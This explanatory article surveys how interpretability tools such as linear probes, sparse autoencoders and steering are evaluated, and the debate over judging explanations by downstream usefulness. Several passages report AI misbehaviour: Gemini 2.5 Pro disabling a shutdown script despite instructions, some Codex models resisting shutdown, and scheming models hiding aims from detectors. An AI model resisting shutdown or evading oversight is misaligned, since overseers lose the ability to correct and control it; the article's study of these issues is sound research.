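# Downstream Usefulness as a Test of Interpretability Explanations

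## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the idea of a downstream task

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers of a large language model choose its architecture and training data, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. This process doesn't produce a description of how the model works, so interpretability researchers try to supply one afterwards. They might conclude, for example, that a certain pattern of numbers corresponds to French text, or that a certain group of components copies names.

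Researchers disagree about how to judge such a description. Some say a good explanation should help with a task that matters outside interpretability, such as catching harmful requests, and should help more than simple methods do. Others say understanding is a scientific goal with its own tests. The dispute began to affect research practice around 2025, when several teams compared sparse autoencoders, then the field's most popular tool, with older techniques that need much less compute, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders.

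### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand of them. This list, called the activation, can be treated as a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most of the work on language models concerns the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds its own output to.

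Much of interpretability rests on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two claims behind this idea: concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the strength of a concept is the distance along its vector. If one direction stands for "French" and another for "angry", an angry French sentence should produce an activation that contains both, and a furious one should produce an activation further along the "angry" direction. The review distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all do, and cites evidence against the strong one. The tools described below need only the weak version, but they will miss anything a model represents in another way.

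Many neurons, each a single number in the activation, respond to several unrelated things, so individual neurons are often a poor place to look for concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few are present at a time.

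### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns the probability that some property is present. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher might collect 1,000 prompts that ask for help with something harmful and 1,000 that do not, run the model on all of them and save the activation at one layer. The researcher then fits a list of weights, w, and a single number, b, in the formula

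probability of "harmful" = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so that the result comes out near 1 on the harmful prompts and near 0 on the others. The term w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the products. The sigmoid function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In a toy network with two numbers per activation, x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 give a total of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it the activation lies. Since w normally has a weight for every dimension, researchers also call this a dense probe.

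Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, which take readings without changing what they measure. High accuracy from a linear probe means that the information is present in the activation and is easy to use, in the sense that one weighted sum can extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference between present and easy to use with a picture of a lion and the same file shown as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains everything the picture does, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

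A simpler way to get a direction than fitting w is to subtract the average activation over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones. Either way, the result depends heavily on the examples, because the direction captures whatever separates the two sets. That may not be the concept the researcher had in mind. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. A probe that merely recognises people will score well if the negative examples are random words, and one that responds to anything political will score well if they are the names of other people.

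### Sparse autoencoders

A probe starts from a concept that somebody has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no labels at all. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on millions or billions of activations from the model they want to study, with the aim of breaking each activation into a few meaningful pieces. In the basic design, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list h, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

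h = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dh + d

Here E and D are matrices of weights, e and d are vectors of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is a latent. Each latent corresponds to one column of D, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents are common, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Because a dictionary can hold far more directions than the activation has dimensions, an SAE can in principle undo superposition.

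Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity penalty is the sum of all the latent values, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one token. Without it, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of latents and explain nothing. For the input "Is Lyon in France?", a 16,384-latent SAE might rebuild the activation at the last token as 4 times a "question mark" direction, plus 3 times a "France" direction, plus 2.5 times a "cities" direction, with the other 16,381 latents at zero.

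The penalty also pushes every active value towards zero, including values that should be large, so the reconstruction is systematically too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), address this by deciding whether a latent is active separately from estimating its size, and applying the penalty only to the first step. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep the k largest latents on each token.

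Training produces numbered latents. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a label for it, such as "question mark". Many papers call the latents "features", a word that also refers to whatever concepts the model itself uses. The distinction matters because much of the disagreement is about whether latents match those concepts.

### Sparse probes and steering

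The latents of an SAE can be the inputs to a classifier. A sparse probe uses the same sigmoid formula as a dense probe but gives nonzero weights to at most k inputs, where k is often between 1 and about 100. Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to neurons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for SAE latents, which is to compute each latent's average value on the positive and negative examples, keep the k latents with the largest difference between the two, and fit weights on those alone. With k = 1, a probe for questions would need only the "question mark" latent and a cut-off. A person can read the labels of the chosen latents to see what the classifier relies on, which is hard to do with thousands of weights. The method still needs labelled examples to choose the latents and fit the weights.

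Steering uses a direction to change a model instead of reading it. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation x with

x + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, work with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Here v can be the average activation on sycophantic replies minus the average on candid ones. They scale each direction so that α = 1 carries the average candid activation exactly onto the average sycophantic one, and a negative α pushes the other way. The direction can equally come from an SAE, as the decoder column of a latent with a promising label.

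A probe can find that activations along a direction differ between two sets of examples even if the model doesn't use that direction. Steering also tests whether the model responds to it. If adding the direction changes what the model writes in the expected way, the later layers are responding to it.

### Scoring a detector

The standard score for a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, AUROC or AUC for short. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of them, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

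AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless". That makes it convenient for comparing methods but incomplete as a guide to deployment because, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out, a filter needs a threshold. The natural default for a probe, a probability of one half, may suit new data badly. AUROC is even less informative about deployment when harmful requests are rare. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones could easily have an AUROC above 0.95. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests that filter catches 90 harmful ones and raises 999 false alarms.

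The choice of test examples matters as much as the score. An in-distribution test uses unseen examples from the same source as the training set. An out-of-distribution test uses a different source or style, such as the same task in another language, or harmful requests inside a jailbreak (a wording designed to get round a model's refusals) that was absent from training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can pick up. Noise is peculiar to the training examples, and an in-distribution test exposes it. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original source but fail elsewhere. True signal holds everywhere. If every harmless prompt in a collection happens to be a question and every harmful one an instruction, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 in distribution by detecting question marks, and only out-of-distribution examples will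 reveal this. Users who want to get past a filter will try wordings that its builders never collected, so the out-of-distribution score is usually more important for safety work.

### How researchers first graded sparse autoencoders

An SAE is harder to evaluate than a probe because, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. Researchers have therefore had to rely on substitutes.

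The earliest substitutes came straight from the training objective. One is L0, the average number of non-zero latents per token, where lower means sparser. The other is fidelity, either as plain reconstruction error or as "loss recovered". To compute loss recovered, researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token:

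loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A new SAE design counted as progress if it gave better fidelity at the same L0.

Loss recovered makes reconstructions look better than they are, because a model with zeros in the middle is so badly broken that almost anything scores well by comparison. With H = 2, H₀ = 12 and H* = 2.5, the score is 95%, although the model's loss has risen by a quarter. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

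Even with better measurements of fidelity, an SAE could be sparse and accurate without being useful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own latent. It would have the best possible sparsity and accuracy, but it would amount to a list of every activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) accordingly call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs.

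The other early approach grades the labels. In Karvonen and colleagues' procedure, one language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description as its label. A language model then sees a mix of new passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random that do not, and has to pick out the active ones using only the label. Its accuracy is the latent's score. This comes closer to what people want from an explanation, but a label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on an earlier version of such a test, because it covered all the right cases and the scoring barely penalized it for covering many wrong ones.

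Averaging label scores across latents can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents each respond to one particular pair of adjacent words, while a few uninterpretable latents are always active and do the actual reconstruction. The average label score would be excellent. Weighting each latent's score by how often it is active corrects for this, and they recommend reporting both the weighted and unweighted averages.

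Even a perfect label score doesn't show that a dictionary is useful. All its latents might have clear labels, such as punctuation, place names and programming languages, while none tracks whether a user means harm. A label also describes only what activates a latent, not how the model's output changes if someone turns the latent up or off. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that the field still had no consensus on how to measure usefulness, and instead asked human raters whether latents made sense to them.

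### Downstream tasks and baselines

Smith and colleagues define a downstream task as one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Flagging requests for help with a crime, including ones in unfamiliar wording, meets this definition, while finding latents with clear labels does not. A company with no interest in neural networks themselves might pay for the flagging. Smith and colleagues also wanted a task with an objective measure of success, and one on which SAEs could plausibly have an advantage.

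Researchers cannot yet test techniques directly on some important goals. For example, they would like to detect models that hide their real aims from their developers, but they have no large collection of natural cases with known answers. They instead use a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Smith and colleagues reason that a technique that will eventually serve such goals should make something new possible now.

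Success on a task means little without a baseline, the simple method that somebody would otherwise use. If an SAE probe ranks 95% of pairs correctly, for example, it is less useful than a linear probe on the same activations that ranks 99% correctly with a fraction of the compute. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard for an interpretability tool is a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks that weren't chosen to suit the tool. The comparisons in the literature fall into five groups.

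| Task | Example | Typical baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Flag prompts in which a user intends harm | Linear probe; a second language model that reads the prompt |
| Steering | Make replies less sycophantic, or suppress dangerous knowledge | Prompting; fine-tuning (further training on examples) |
| Editing | Change one stored fact and leave the rest alone | Fine-tuning; the same edit at a different layer |
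| Debugging | Find misleading patterns in a dataset, or stop a classifier relying on gender | Reading examples by hand; keyword search |
| Auditing | Find a hidden goal that another team has planted in a model | Questioning the model; searching its training data |

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas editing permanently changes its weights. Editing draws on interpretability techniques such as causal tracing, which researchers use to look for the layers where a model stores a fact.

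Detecting, steering and editing begin with a known target, so researchers can usually collect examples of it and use them to train a linear probe or fine-tune the model. Debugging and auditing often begin without one, because the engineer does not know which quirk of the dataset is causing the trouble and the auditor does not know what the hidden goal is. Smith and colleagues give this as a reason to expect methods that need no labels, including SAEs, to be useful for safety work, since a probe can only be trained to detect what somebody has thought to label.

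## The view that an explanation must help with a task

The demand that explanations help with a task is older than sparse autoencoders. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few nonzero weights, and then looked for the best model in that class. Neither approach let researchers compare explanations of different kinds.

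### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. On their account, people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs none, because people have tested it enough to trust it. A clinical system that recommends treatments to lower cholesterol may need one, because its designers may not have considered whether patients will keep taking the pills. Optimizing the system further would never reveal that omission, but a doctor who sees the system's reasons might notice it.

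Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has real people do the real task. For an explanation meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers measure how well doctors diagnose with it and compare it with explanations written by other humans. Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead measures a formal property, such as sparsity, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model in question.

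Most of the early scores for SAEs are functionally grounded. L0 and loss recovered are formal properties, and researchers optimized them before anyone had shown that they tracked something people needed. Label scoring is closer to the human-grounded level, except that a language model does the task instead of a human volunteer.

Doshi-Velez and Kim held that an evaluation should match the paper's claim, so not every paper needs to include a real application. A researcher who claims only to have built a sparser model may test only for sparsity, while one who claims to help doctors has to involve doctors. They also imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells, which researchers could use to learn which kinds of method suit which kinds of task. They expected this to be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application. The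 comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods since 2024 would fill a few cells of such a table.

### Interpretability as engineering

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a more demanding case in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts begun in February 2023. He observed that interpretability had a role in almost every plan for making AI safe, yet engineers found little use for its tools. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he said the value of interpretability lies in finding bugs and guiding their repair. If so, researchers can measure that value by the bugs interpretability helps them find and fix.

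His best-known illustration is a parable in *EIS II* (Casper, 2023) based on a real incident. In 2015, users discovered that a Google image-recognition system often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix it. Alice, an expert in the inner workings of networks, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When somebody edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people and suggests collecting better data and retraining, which mostly works. A reader of the post pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was cruder than either, and just stopped the system from labelling anything a gorilla.

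Casper wrote the ending himself, so the parable can't show how often people like Alice lose to people like Bob. It does illustrate his view that, to an engineer, "this model handles 85% of the data correctly", "this dataset has a bias, so the model probably has it too" and "these neurons form a circuit that does X" are all facts of the same type, and each is as valuable as what it helps somebody do. He quotes a 2020 paper by Krishnan, who argued that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as fairness or safety, and that treating interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions. Casper concludes that nobody should grade different classes of solution "on different curves".

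Casper considers intuition inadequate and ad hoc measures too weak for evaluating explanations, and wants tests based on tasks that matter to engineers. A researcher could use an explanation to predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, or to guide an edit that changes the model's behavior. The most ambitious option is to replace the model with a simpler program reverse-engineered from it. Failure at any of these tasks would be easy to see, as it was with Alice's edit.

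One objection is that understanding a model's mechanisms might be uniquely suited to the worst danger, a model that behaves well until it has a chance to betray its developers. Casper replies that AI could do immense harm in many ways that involve no deception, and that mechanistic work isn't the only approach to deception. Another reader objected to the single curve itself, pointing out that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect, and people sensibly judged them separately until the technology matured. The comparison is a good reason to fund a technology that still performs worse than its rivals, but a poor reason for an engineer with a faulty model to use it today.

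### North Stars and proxy tasks

Casper criticized the interpretability community from an engineer's point of view. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had spent years trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and they announced that this was no longer their guiding aim. Their overall goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to turn out well, and they want their research to be useful within about ten years.

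They ask researchers to begin with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would clearly help with AGI, and then to choose a proxy task for it. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make the researcher believe that the North Star was closer. For example, training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. The North Star is to control what a model learns despite the cue. The proxy task is to fine-tune a model on data in which every example contains such a cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Researchers whom the team supervised first tried several ideas that failed, including removing unwanted concepts from the training updates. They then succeeded by removing the directions for those concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. Because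 they had fixed the task in advance, they could see that the earlier ideas had failed.

A proxy task resembles a downstream task, but Nanda and colleagues use a different name because they think a downstream task helps researchers reach true conclusions, which may still be unimportant. The North Star is meant to make those conclusions important. The word "proxy" is also a warning that a team can lose sight of the goal by optimizing too hard for the proxy.

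The task can be about understanding. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply with harmful ones, and anyone can check this. The team rejects validation that only makes sense inside interpretability. They consider a latent's causal effect, together with a label suggesting "the model knows this is a test", to be weak evidence. It would be better evidence if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changed how often the model resorts to blackmail.

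Their other main recommendation, "method minimalism", is to try the simplest methods first and build something complicated only when those have failed. Their example is a study of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model received a warning that it would shut down before finishing them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like an AI protecting itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, so they did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not cover every model, since Palisade, another research group, later found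 that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

The recommendation is mostly about the order of work, and the team says it would welcome a highly complex method that verifiably did better on an important task. The team also says researchers can explore out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that confirms their findings. If they find none after a genuine effort, the team advises moving on.

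### Why reconstruction scores taught the team so little

The strongest part of the DeepMind case is the team's account of its own mistake. The team adopted SAEs hoping they would give an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much other work easier. For the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper that popularized the method, the team measured progress by fidelity at a given L0. It found better designs and confirmed that nothing broke on very large models, but Nanda and colleagues say they learned little about whether the original hope was realistic. Nanda said the same in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and called the metrics "pretty mediocre".

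The team could use reconstruction scores to rank SAEs, but not to decide whether to keep working on SAEs at all. Suppose a new design cuts reconstruction error by a fifth at the same L0. Zero error would be a clear success, but nobody expects it, and the team couldn't say how low the error had to be or what an SAE with a given error could do. Whether the score got better or worse, they couldn't tell from it if the approach was about to work or was failing.

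Testing on tasks gave clearer results. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Researchers also got poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from models, but better results using them to discover things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that SAEs suit open-ended discovery, and that building a dataset works better when the target is already known. They doubt they could have reached this conclusion confidently from reconstruction scores.

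This argument shows that a score is uninformative when nobody knows how it relates to usefulness, not that reconstruction never matters. If someone established that SAEs below a certain reconstruction error reliably beat probes, for example, that error would become a useful number. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the same kind of support for any formal proxy.

This experience led Nanda and colleagues to their most contentious claim, that ambitious reverse-engineering should also be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". They cite several obstacles that remain after years of work. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away, and networks can partly compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes experiments harder to interpret. They still see the ambitious work as one bet among several, disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work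 is worth, and accept that the biggest breakthroughs may come from undirected research. But they think the next researcher to join the field would do more good working on a safety-relevant task.

### Actionable interpretability

Nanda and colleagues wrote advice for people who share their goal, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for the whole field. It calls interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. A decision counts as an action only if a human makes it because of the insight and would not have made it otherwise. If an engineer would have retrained a faulty classifier anyway, the retraining does not make an explanation of the fault actionable, however accurate the explanation is.

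They treat actionability as a matter of degree and measure it on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action. "This could inform safety research" ranks near the bottom, and an exact procedure with implementation details ranks at the top. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action works, ranging from an untested hypothesis to a systematic evaluation.

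Orgad and colleagues rate proposals for checking scientific models, so that people can trust their predictions, as high on concreteness but low on validation. Their example of work that is high on both is a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to human players. A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues scores low on both. It described certain layers of language models as a kind of lookup table and recommended no action, but it later motivated methods for editing facts in models. A strict reviewer in 2021 could have rejected it as useless. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work "imperative" for the field, so they must accept that some valuable papers will fail their standard when they first appear.

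The 2026 paper's evidence that the field has a problem is suggestive but thin. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The workshop probably attracted people who already cared about applications, so the share could be higher across the field. But a single reviewer was enough to flag a paper, and there is no comparable figure for other branches of machine learning. The paper also cites a 2024 study of interpretability's influence on language research by Mosbach and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2026 paper. The 2024 study found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their concepts. Most citations don't credit those papers with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. This supports the claim that interpretability has had little practical impact,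 although someone who values understanding for its own sake could see it as a success.

Orgad and colleagues blame incentives for much of this. Researchers can publish a new interpretability method without showing an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". They also say the field is "grading on a curve", meaning that it compares interpretability methods only with each other. An SAE that steers a model better than last year's SAE can then look like progress even if a well-written prompt works better.

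For work that changes what a model does, they propose four criteria:

- *Comparative utility* is the gain over standard methods such as prompting or fine-tuning, measured with ordinary metrics. A researcher who steers a model with SAEs to refuse harmful requests should check whether a targeted prompt, or a small amount of fine-tuning, would have done as well.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether the explanation names the parts that really do the computation. If a researcher claims to have found the component that compares two items when a model sorts a list, then intervening on it should reliably swap two chosen items in the output.
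- *Generalization* is whether the finding holds for other inputs, training runs, architectures and sizes of model, without researchers having to discover it again each time.
- *Specificity* is whether the named part is linked to the target in particular. If a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the tone but leave the facts, and the model's performance on unrelated tasks, alone.

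Of the criteria listed, only comparative utility strictly requires an explanation to be useful outside interpretability. A scientist with no interest in applications would also want explanations to be faithful, general and specific, so the list is more compatible with basic research than the word "actionable" suggests. The dispute is about comparative utility, because an explanation could meet those three criteria and still help less with a task than a prompt does.

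Orgad and colleagues use other tests when a person takes the action, such as a radiologist deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. The main one is whether the explanation improves the person's decisions or speed, which is Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation. Orgad and colleagues warn that explanations did not reliably improve human performance in earlier research.

### How much depends on the test

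People who agree that explanations should be tested on practical tasks disagree about what should follow when an explanation fails. In the mildest view, tasks are one check among several. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, starts from a question or an odd behaviour and tries many things until he understands it. According to Nanda and colleagues, he finds objective tasks useful for validation at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. He might never have found his best results if he had begun with a task. Orgad and colleagues are a little stricter. They want actionability to be a core criterion for the field, but not a requirement for every project. Nanda and colleagues, like Casper, make practical usefulness the main criterion, and so favour work that delivers it over work that repeatedly fails to.

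The sceptics go further and think that interpretability, or a large part of it, has already had enough time to prove useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of effort and millions of dollars. They want funders to scale the work down and strategists to assume that it will fail. They also argue that failure is to be expected because a modern model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need such a large model. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

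The compression argument is a strong objection to the hope of a complete and readable account of a model. It is weaker against partial explanations, since a doctor can usefully know that a patient's chest pain comes from the heart without a full account of the body. The historical evidence cited for the conclusion is also mixed. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, but which barely changed when researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random values. Another is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. Those explanations failed tests of faithfulness and generalization, which is little evidence about whether true explanations are useful. Of the main examples, only sparse autoencoders clearly lost to a simple baseline on a practical task.

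Hendrycks and Hiscott also support some work on model internals. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and uses those patterns to steer a model, and they say it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. Nanda and colleagues use closely related techniques in what they call pragmatic interpretability. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about whether anyone should still try to reverse-engineer models in detail.

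In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) argued more broadly that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he expected that ordinary prompting would have contributed more than interpretability. The Gemini shutdown study fits his expectation fairly well, although the researchers ruled out a sinister motive instead of confirming one. He also accused the field of judging its own results too generously. In 2023, researchers who had not analysed any internal mechanism found text strings that broke the safety training of leading chatbots. Segerie suspected that the safety community would have been far more excited if the same result had come from interpretability researchers.

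Much of Segerie's case is that too many people work on interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, were on interpretability, and he thought many of the people doing them could reduce risk more by working on evaluations, regulation or public communication. He still wanted some researchers to stay in the field. His argument doesn't depend on interpretability being worthless, because a field can pass a usefulness test and still have too many people in it.

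In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replied to sceptics in general, without naming these authors. He answered the claim that models are too complex to explain by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and so should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway. He answered the claim that engineers need results rather than theories by comparing AI to epidemiology, which he said would be foolish to do without genetics. He also gave examples to counter the claim that interpretability has improved nothing. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus visualized what an image classifier was responding to and used what they saw to build a better one. Later, other researchers discovered "induction heads", components that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it in the text, and this discovery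 led to better designs for a rival type of language model.

Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include the informal analysis engineers do while improving a model. Under that definition, it would be surprising if interpretability had not helped, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were criticizing something much narrower. His examples show that looking inside networks can help, but they don't show that the field's specialized methods work better than informal analysis, which is the comparison Casper asked for.

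Potts largely conceded the point on safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit that caused it. Potts said he still had no success story as of August 2025. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for the day when such testing stopped working. Nanda and colleagues later proposed a candidate success story, Anthropic's use of steering to stop a model from recognizing safety tests.

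### Which tasks count

Potts advised interpretability researchers to seek more concrete wins in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety". For Nanda and colleagues, moving away from safety would largely defeat the purpose, since their guiding goals, or "North Stars", all relate to AGI. Segerie would object more strongly. He worries that interpretability insights will speed up AI development before anyone can control the results, and that they are easier to use for making models more capable than for making them safer. Orgad and colleagues describe the same disagreement and favor a broader standard, in which both safety and performance count.

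Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, a language-model architecture that competes with the standard one, and give it as an example of interpretability shaping future models. Segerie cites the same line of work as evidence that interpretability already helps capabilities, and counts this as a harm. Both accept that the explanation was useful, so comparing it with a baseline could not settle whether its influence was good or bad.

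## The view that understanding has its own tests

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Other researchers defended that aim, most directly Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the 16-million-latent SAE. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Gao (2025) accepted that more modest work brings benefits sooner. He argued that full understanding would be more valuable in the long run, and that researchers can measure progress towards it without using tasks from outside interpretability. He was giving his own opinion, not that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

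### What understanding might add

Gao begins with cases where we can't tell from a model's behaviour why it behaves that way. An honest model and a scheming model may both pass every test. The scheming model hides its real aims and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values on each run. Each run gives the programmer only a little information, which can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program's state directly and notice several wrong assumptions at once.

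The argument is strongest where simple tests are no longer enough. In the Gemini shutdown study, the researchers only had to read the model's reasoning and clarify one instruction. But a scheming model might write nothing incriminating. A commenter on Gao's post raised the further problem that developers who use a detector to correct a model also give it an incentive to hide whatever the detector picks up. The commenter thought a full understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause directly.

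Gao also expects knowledge of why a method works to remain useful beyond the models it came from. AGI will probably look very different from current systems. He compares safety methods that nobody understands to fixing broken software by switching settings until it runs again, which may work but leaves nobody knowing what would break it.

How much knowledge carries over depends on whether different networks solve problems in the same way, a property that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of this style of research, calls universality. In *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), he writes that if universality holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it on each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. Olah expects universality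 to hold at least in part.

The Google DeepMind team agrees that people who expect AGI to be very different from language models have a reason to prefer basic science. But it argues that they should also be less excited about nearly all experimental safety work, and it expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current ones. The team also doubts that researchers can tell in advance which findings will transfer, and says much existing interpretability work has transferred poorly. One exception it gives is superposition, which has stayed relevant for years and across architectures.

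### Gao's two measures

Both sides want feedback on whether research is working. Gao thinks ambitious interpretability already has good sources of this feedback and describes two measures, feature quality and circuit faithfulness.

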